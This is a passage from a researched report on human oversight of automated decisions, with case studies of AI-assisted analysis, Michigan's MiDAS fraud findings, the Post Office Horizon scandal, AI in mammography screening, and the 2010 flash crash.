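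The trial didn't assign anyone to decide first, but the 38 cases in which analysts did so allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that analysts split evenly before hearing from the agent. Of the half who agree with it, 94% keep their view, and of the half who disagree, 60% switch. About 77% then agree with the agent, and two analysts differ about 35% of the time instead of 24%, which recovers less than half of the lost disagreement. The actual recovery may be smaller, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who are asked for one.

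If analysts wrote down their choices before hearing the agent, and somebody compared them, their organisation would still know that its experts had been divided, even if some later changed their minds for good reasons. An investigator could also see who had changed their mind and which argument had persuaded them. This takes time, and people already complain that human review is slow. Cornelißen reports that the researchers advise teams to choose which decisions really need independent judgment and set aside time for those.

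Organisations could also use agents with different leanings. If a separate coin flip sets each agent's preferences, as in the trial, two analysts again differ half the time. If their agents have opposite preferences, they differ 76% of the time, more than they would without AI. This disagreement shows a board that the conclusion depends on a debatable choice, although it doesn't draw on anyone's experience. Buying models from different companies would be simpler, but it would restore little disagreement if the models shared the same preferences.

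A single agent could present the best case for each option, but in the trial it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. Turner recommends giving agents standing instructions to explain this, and wants analysts to be able to say how their conclusions would change under the alternatives before they sign anything. Four decisions with two options each make 16 possible analyses, which an agent could run quickly but a person would find tedious. If nine of the 16 put the gain above the board's threshold and seven put it below, the board would know that the data hadn't settled the matter, even if all its analysts agreed.

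## Unemployment-fraud decisions in Michigan, with and without a caseworker

Between 2013 and 2015, the state of Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment-benefit fraud. An accusation of fraud can be plainly wrong, so these mistakes can be counted, unlike those of Anthropic's analysts, who chose between defensible options. A computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) handled some cases alone, and a caseworker took part in others. The state later reviewed both groups, so there are figures for the same kind of decision with and without a person.

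### How MiDAS accused people

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency brought MiDAS into full use in October 2013, replacing a system that was about thirty years old. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted to stop improper payments, answer claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015), an investigation by a Detroit newspaper, reports that a cut of about that size coincided with the launch, while the agency still had a large backlog of claims from the recession.

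An accusation usually began with a mismatch between an employer's records and what the claimant had told the agency. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a pretrial ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes what happened next. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If she didn't reply, the agency's rules treated her as having deliberately lied. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when she said she hadn't meant to give false information. The program had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

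The agency mailed each notice to the claimant's last known address, or put it in her online account and emailed her to check it. Many people had moved, or had found work and stopped checking their accounts. They had 30 days to appeal, after which MiDAS billed them for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, faced a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 in benefits. If people didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Michigan Public (2015), a radio network, reported that some first learned of the accusation when the state took their money.

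The agency created some of the mismatches itself, because employers reported wages by the quarter and it often spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman is out of work for seven weeks and then earns $1,000 a week for six. Her employer reports $6,000, and the agency records about $462 for every week, including the seven in which she truthfully claimed benefits.

In June 2015, Metro Times attended a hearing on a case like this. The claimant knew she had started her job on Valentine's Day because she had brought cookies, and her employer's representative had no record of any earlier work. Her lawyer showed the judge a spreadsheet of the averaged wages. The judge dismissed the fraud finding and the bill of more than $11,000 that came with it.

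### What the state's reviews found

News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of 22,427 cases, finished in late 2016, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The agency published its final results the next year in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

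| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% was therefore an interim figure. If the final count includes all the cases from 2016, the agency reversed about 75% of the cases it added later. The reversal rate for cases with an investigator also fell slightly, from 47.5% partway through the review to 44% at the end.

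In the appealed cases that the state's auditor reviewed, judges upheld the agency's findings of deliberate misrepresentation only 8% of the time, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% includes cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, and people with a good defence may have been more likely to appeal.

The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat, so a reversal didn't always mean that it owed them money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals of findings that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. The US Department of Labor no longer allowed this, and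 the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some of these accusations were unproven rather than disproved. An unproven accusation is still a serious error when the penalty is four times the debt.

Before it bought MiDAS, the state had figures that should have made it wary. The legislature's fiscal agency put fraudulent payments in 2009 at $25.9 million, about 10% of the $266.4 million in total overpayments that year, according to Metro Times. A rule that treated every overpayment as fraud would have been wrong about 90% of the time, measured in dollars, which is close to the error rate the reviews later found.

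### What the caseworkers added

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often. But nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the investigators may account for little of the difference. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the investigators' cases as also including contact with the claimant. Claimants the agency reached differ from those who had moved and never saw the questionnaire. Cases decided only on a claimant's failure to respond contain no evidence of intent, so reviewers would naturally reverse many of them.

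The comparison could also make the investigators look worse than they were. The agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the figures leave out false accusations that investigators looked into and dropped. Suppose that investigators received the same mix of cases as the computer, with 85 false accusations in every 100. If they dropped 73 of the false ones and kept all 15 true ones, 12 of the remaining 27 would be false, which is 44%. In that case, they would have caught 86% of the false accusations. But the published figures are also compatible with investigators having received stronger cases and dropped none.

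"Staff involvement" was sometimes minimal. In the case of Hyon Pak, another of the five, an employee typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the case, and the computer closed it about four hours later. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, but according to the record, the computer moved her cases through their final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

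When employees made the decision, they often applied the same rules as the computer. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every step but one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and the agency issued another fraud finding in January 2015. Davison says she learned of it only when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. She appealed and won in May 2017.

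The rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant didn't reply, so even a fresh and attentive examiner would have found Davison guilty. A person adds little protection if her only task is to check whether a form has arrived. This problem is different from the approval fatigue in Anthropic's trial.

CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each of the computer's decisions. But under its proposal, only examiners who disagreed with the computer would need a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. That reluctance was probably sensible, given how few overpayments involved fraud.

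Some of the mistakes were easy to prevent. In 15% of the reversals with staff involvement, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was in the file. The evidence suggests that decisions involving staff had fewer errors, but that thousands of errors remained because the agency didn't allow or require staff to look for information the computer didn't have.

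### From the first complaints to the settlement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS comes into full use |
| April 2015 | Claimants' lawyers sue in federal court; the backlog of appeals peaks at more than 26,000 |
| August 2015 | The agency stops fully automated fraud findings |
| November 2015 | The US Department of Labor formally finds that the practice broke federal rules |
| January 2017 | The agency extends its review to findings that involved staff |
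| August 2017 | The agency completes the review and is refunding $20.8 million |
| July 2022 | Michigan's Supreme Court allows claimants to seek damages |
| January 2024 | A court approves a $20 million settlement |

People outside the agency noticed the problem first. Charette writes that lawyers and advocates saw a sharp rise in appeals by people accused of fraud, and that the accusations repeatedly failed to hold up. Finding the cause was harder. In Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015), Tony Paris of the Sugar Law Center, which brought the federal case, complained that the notices didn't explain where the supposed discrepancy came from. Lawyers had to work this out from individual cases, as in the hearing about the Valentine's Day job.

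MiDAS ran for about 22 months before the agency stopped its automated fraud findings. In that time it made an average of about 60 findings a day without human involvement, about 51 of which were wrong. Stopping six months earlier would have prevented roughly 9,000 false accusations.

Even a prompt appeal could take a long time to work. On 3 December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015, according to the docket filed with the Michigan Supreme Court (2021). Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money. The agency had taken about ten months to review information he had already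 submitted. The lawsuit may have sped up the review, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Bauserman's suit became the class action that ended in the $20 million settlement. An appeals court dismissed it in 2017 as filed too late. In 2019 the state Supreme Court revived it for Bauserman and one other plaintiff, ruling that the six-month filing period began when their property was seized. In *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the Michigan Attorney General promised payments in early 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings ended.

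About 3,000 people shared in the settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves. Charette reports that people had also declared bankruptcy, lost their homes and seen their reputations ruined, and a refund years later couldn't reverse that.

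### Why people inside the agency did not stop it

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court noted that the record doesn't make clear which director he told. Geskey and the manager in charge of the new technology looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud and, according to the manager, found that it did not.

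Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, testified that she was unaware of any real problems with MiDAS despite the bad press. She also said that she ordered the automated findings to stop because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Employees therefore helped stop the errors, but by then claimants had sued and newspapers had investigated. In September 2015 a federal official told her that a computer was not allowed to make these decisions, which is a stricter rule than the European Union's later requirement of human oversight. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

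The agency's division of work kept complaints from reaching the people who could act on them. The head of debt collection spoke to accused claimants by phone, but she had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and could not stop collection. Her staff told callers who questioned a fraud finding to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy unit prepared files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were sound.

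The mistakes also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. This doesn't prove that anyone tolerated the errors for the revenue. But if the agency had overpaid claimants by the same amount, it would have had a shortfall, and somebody would have looked for the cause.

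After August 2015, trained staff made every fraud finding, and Michigan later outlawed findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. One critic told Metro Times that employees were still following many of the same abusive standards. He gave no figures, but Davison's case shows how that could happen.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In Britain, people took part in every decision, and the errors lasted much longer. The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Post Office investigators questioned the sub-postmasters, Post Office lawyers brought most of the prosecutions, and magistrates, judges and juries heard the cases. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.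 Some went to prison, and some had pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge.

Again, mostly outsiders exposed the faults. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published sub-postmasters' stories in 2009, and 555 people led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates later sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024. The High Court's ruling came 20 years after the first installations, whereas Michigan switched off its automated findings after 22 months.

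The slow pace of human prosecutions kept the number of British victims down, as the argument for human decisions predicts, but it may also have delayed the discovery of Horizon's faults by making them harder to notice. The nine hundred convictions over sixteen years came to about one a week, spread across courts all over the country, and many sub-postmasters said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. MiDAS made about 60 findings a day, and the resulting appeals reached one hearing system and a small group of lawyers, who could see the pattern. The cases also differ in that a criminal conviction is much harder to overturn than a benefits decision.

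### Who has to prove the computer wrong

Both systems left the accused to prove that the computer had made a mistake. Michigan treated claimants who didn't respond as guilty. In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

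The presumption saves a lot of time when nobody seriously doubts the machine, but it works badly for rare events. In an invented example, accounting software wrongly reports a large shortfall in one branch in a thousand each year, and one sub-postmaster in a thousand steals. Among 10,000 branches, there would be about 10 false shortfalls and 10 real ones. The software is correct for 99.9% of the honest branches, yet about half of the people it appears to incriminate are innocent. A court that hears only that the software is very reliable would convict all of them.

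A sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults to overcome the presumption, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Fault records disclosed in the civil case helped the claimants show that Horizon was unreliable and that remote changes were possible. A fairer rule would make the party relying on a disputed computer record disclose the system's known faults and show that they didn't affect the case. This would add work, so a court might require it only when the record is the main evidence against someone.

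Records mattered in Michigan too, because MiDAS noted whether an employee or the computer had taken each step, which let the federal court see how little some employees had done. Older decisions could be harder to check. Government Technology describes a 2014 appeal over unemployment benefits in which the agency said it couldn't find its original decision because the decision predated MiDAS.

A judge could cancel one finding on appeal, but MiDAS went on making others, and relatively few people appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 of some 67,700 fraud cases in the agency's final count, or about 7%. Many people had missed the deadline, and Metro Times reports that those accused of fraud lost access to the legal advocate Michigan otherwise provided. The state had to review all the files to help the other 93%, and it did so only after lawsuits and pressure from federal officials.

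Courts couldn't always repair the damage either. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law.

Correcting errors in both countries depended much less on involving a person in each decision than on giving someone evidence that the computer didn't have. The Michigan judge heard from the employer about a starting date. British juries mostly saw Horizon's figures and convicted, while the High Court considered the fault records and the experience of hundreds of branches together. If the Michigan agency had required a caseworker to telephone the claimant and the employer, she could have had some of the evidence the computer lacked before anyone lost money. The agency could also have used appeals to test the system by agreeing in advance to suspend automated findings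 if judges overturned most of the first hundred appealed. Since judges upheld only 8%, the agency might then have stopped issuing automated findings well before August 2015.

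## Breast-cancer screening with AI and radiologists

Claimants in Michigan had to appeal or sue before the state admitted that it had wrongly accused them. A missed breast cancer is usually discovered without a formal complaint, because the tumour grows until a doctor diagnoses it. Sweden records these diagnoses in cancer registries, so researchers in a large randomized trial of AI could count the cancers that screening had missed. Other researchers have given doctors wrong suggestions to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong.

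### Double reading and the MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), though many countries are short of radiologists. Radiologists either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and two of them meet to decide difficult cases. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* suggests that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings.

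The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place in the Skåne region of southern Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists first looked at these scans without the marks.

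Radiologists still decided whether to recall or clear each woman, so a human was in the loop at that step. The program dropped the second reader for about 92% of scans without needing anyone's approval.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
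| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first four rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the last from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false alarms.

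The radiologists using AI also did 44% less reading. At 50 scans an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 970 hours. In screening, the complaint that human review is too slow is mostly about staffing, since a woman can wait a few days for her result. MASAI eased the staffing shortage by reserving second readings for the scans most likely to show cancer.

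### How missed cancers come to light

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Often the woman has felt a lump. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the screening program or the radiologist who cleared her, so it is an independent check on whether she had cancer.

An interval cancer doesn't prove that anyone misread the scan, because some tumours appear or grow quickly after screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82, even in hindsight. MASAI assigned women to its two groups at random,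 so both should have had about the same number of fast-growing tumours. A large difference in interval cancers between the groups would therefore point to how radiologists read the scans.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group narrowly met that standard. The lower number with AI could easily be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not designed to show that AI was better on this measure.

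Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 or so would not have surfaced within two years under double reading. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and some might never have harmed anyone. Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of all known cancers with AI and 73.8% without, but finding harmless cancers also raises this percentage. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the extra 76 cancers were invasive and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, which is some reassurance. The trial did not measure deaths.

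This way of finding mistakes is slow. The result on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman entered the trial. To catch a serious problem earlier, Lång and colleagues planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. The actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000. They also monitored the recall rate throughout, because a drop might have meant radiologists were missing cancers.

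A single clinic could hardly have noticed a moderate rise in missed cancers. A clinic screening 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers with double reading and about 21 if the number rose by 20%, but chance alone commonly changes such a count by four. The trial therefore needed about 100,000 women. The radiologists in the loop could not have detected such a rise from their own cases, however carefully they worked.

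Noticing a missed cancer also doesn't undo the harm, because the woman has already lost treatment time. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Counting them mostly benefits women screened later.

Someone must collect data on outcomes before they can reveal mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen both kinds of error, but only one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how often the program failed.

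Lång and colleagues are storing the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run updated programs on them and compare the scores with known diagnoses. This could expose a bad update in days instead of years, but it wouldn't show how radiologists would react to the new scores. Live monitoring would still be necessary. When NHS screening services in Britain ran Google's mammography program on current scans, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the cut-off for suspicion needed adjusting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

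### Did the radiologists really check the AI?

The MASAI radiologists often overruled the program, unlike people who approve 97% of an AI agent's permission prompts. The program flagged 655 scans as extra high risk, roughly the top 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the warning was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%, or about 255. If they had also recalled the other 400, and none had cancer, false alarms in the AI group would have risen by about half.

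One likely reason is feedback. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman can learn of the false alarm within weeks, when further tests come back clear, but one who clears a woman with cancer may see no consequence for two years. Radiologists may therefore be better at dismissing false warnings than at recognising true ones. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the same version of Transpara gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, so some of the 400 dismissed warnings may have been correct.

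The radiologists also had information that the program lacked. They recalled 169 of the 1,110 women in the AI group because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

Lång and colleagues intended the risk scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a high score to make a reader more alert and a low one to make her less likely to raise a false alarm. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate had not risen. But that rate can only reveal whether radiologists believed false warnings. Too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, and the later count of interval cancers, which is better evidence of those, also showed no harm overall.

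The researchers warned that good results could make radiologists rely too much on AI over time. Radiologists working with AI found 20% more cancers in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity, and perhaps trust, could explain the improvement. That trust would do harm if the program got worse.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

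In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested directly whether radiologists catch bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had supplied the ratings. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

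| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column effectively shows how often radiologists caught wrong AI suggestions. The most experienced radiologists caught them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread over half of these scans. Some of the scans may have been hard to rate even without a wrong suggestion, since the comparison doesn't show how radiologists would have rated them with no suggestion.

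Average accuracy can hide this weakness. If the program is wrong on 5% of scans, very experienced readers with these catch rates would be right 80.5% of the time, barely below the 82.3% they reach when it is always right. At the experiment's 30% error rate, they would be right 71% of the time. Programs in clinical use are wrong far less often than that, and no patient depended on the answers, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled by the program but not how much harm this does in practice.

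A later eye-tracking study supports the finding, although it examined a different kind of error. Ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 scans with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, but with them only 39%. This study does have an unaided comparison, but it is small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

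These results are compatible with MASAI's, because readers can become worse at catching a program's mistakes and still find more cancers overall. Suppose a program flags 90 of 100 cancers and readers confirm 90% of those, or 81. If they also find 39% of the ten it missed, they find about 85 in all, compared with 71 without the program. The two percentages come from the eye-tracking study, and the other figures are invented.

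Telling doctors about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

In another experiment, incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. In ordinary double reading in Skåne, the second radiologist can see what the first one concluded, so she may be a less independent check than she appears.

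### Does AI erode doctors' skills?

A radiologist can overrule an AI system only if she can still read mammograms well herself. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why automation makes this difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so the operator will be out of practice when she has to take over. She may also need more skill than usual, because machines tend to fail in unusual conditions.

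Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope because they learned the work before it was automated, but their successors will never have done it by hand. She recommended regular manual practice or simulator training. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training because they rarely have to intervene.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points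 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not assign AI to patients at random, and three months is a short period. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed likely to have growths, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several factors and still found a decline, but Sánchez is right to treat it as an early signal.

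A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' ability to detect polyps after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, this last rate was not clearly different from the first.

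The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and had time to recover. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have lost little skill because AI hadn't improved their results and they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a real decline, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

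Some loss of skill might be worth accepting if AI is nearly always available. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 14 points. If a clinic had both that gain and the 6-point loss seen in Poland, its doctors would find adenomas in more colonoscopies overall as long as they had AI for more than 30% of them. The clinic would still find it harder to stop using AI, the kind of dependence Collingridge warned about. For experienced doctors like those in Norway, who gained nothing from AI, using it would not be worth even a small loss of skill.

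In MASAI, radiologists still read every scan, so they kept practising. But a radiologist who used to read 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800 if her clinic divided the reduced work equally. Radiologists also needed their old skills during the trial, because the software failed on 342 scans and they had to read those in the ordinary way.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

MASAI's safety analysis gives an idea of what would happen if a program cleared some scans by itself. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them. If no one had read those scans, these six cancers would have been missed, and the group would have had 238 cancers found instead of 244. That is still more than the 203 found in the double-reading group, and radiologists would have saved another two-thirds of their readings.

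A Spanish study published in March 2026 has since tried this in practice. The research, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, covered 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, and Allegretto reports on it in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Transpara cleared the low-risk scans, about two-thirds of the total, without a human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

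Recalls also rose, from 48 to 55 per 1,000 women, so about six more women had a false alarm for each additional cancer detected. Cancer detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. In MASAI, by contrast, false alarms hardly changed.

Nobody read two-thirds of the scans, so the extra cancers must have been found in the third that radiologists read with the AI. They outnumbered any cancers that the program wrongly cleared. The study therefore supports the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show that removing people from the low-risk scans improved anything except the workload. Counting interval cancers among the women the program cleared would test that step better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of research up to 2025, concluded that the evidence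 did not yet support replacing radiologists altogether.

People are out of the loop for those low-risk scans, but society can still discover the program's mistakes, because a missed tumour grows and a registry records it whether or not a radiologist looked at the scan. Having people read a random sample of the cleared scans would add little. At MASAI's rate of one cancer in about 5,000 such scans, they would need to read 50,000 to find ten cancers. Matching the program's decisions with later diagnoses covers every woman and costs much less, but it can take two years to reveal a problem that a second look might have caught the same day.

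## Automated share trading: halts and cancelled trades

A mistake in share trading can move prices within seconds. Computer programs do most of the trading, much too fast for anyone to approve each purchase or sale. Stock markets are therefore a test of whether speed alone makes errors impossible to correct. Regulators have reconstructed two American cases in detail, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 and the software failure at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012.

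### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that autumn, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of its summary. Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both manual trading and several programs. This time it used a single program, which aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and completed the sale in 20 minutes.

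The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then passed them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In about 15 seconds after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. For that volume, the rule required the program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts, although hardly any new buyers had arrived.

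The price fell 1.7% in those seconds. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange, said the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the halt. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Nobody chose that moment to pause trading, and five seconds gave people little time to reconsider. The regulators concluded that the pause eased the pressure to sell and let buyers return, though one event can't prove that the fall would have continued without it. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. So the recovery didn't depend on anyone finding and stopping the program that had helped to cause the crash.

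The worst disruption in individual shares came after the futures market began to recover, partly because of human decisions. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before restarting. Staff worried that their data were wrong, or that they hadn't heard about some catastrophe. Some firms offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

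With so few buyers left, some orders to sell "at the market" could be filled only at stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that nobody expects to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented such trades. That seems right, because almost anyone asked to confirm the sale of a $40 share for a penny would refuse. But setting a minimum price on the order would also have prevented the sale, without anyone having to watch it.

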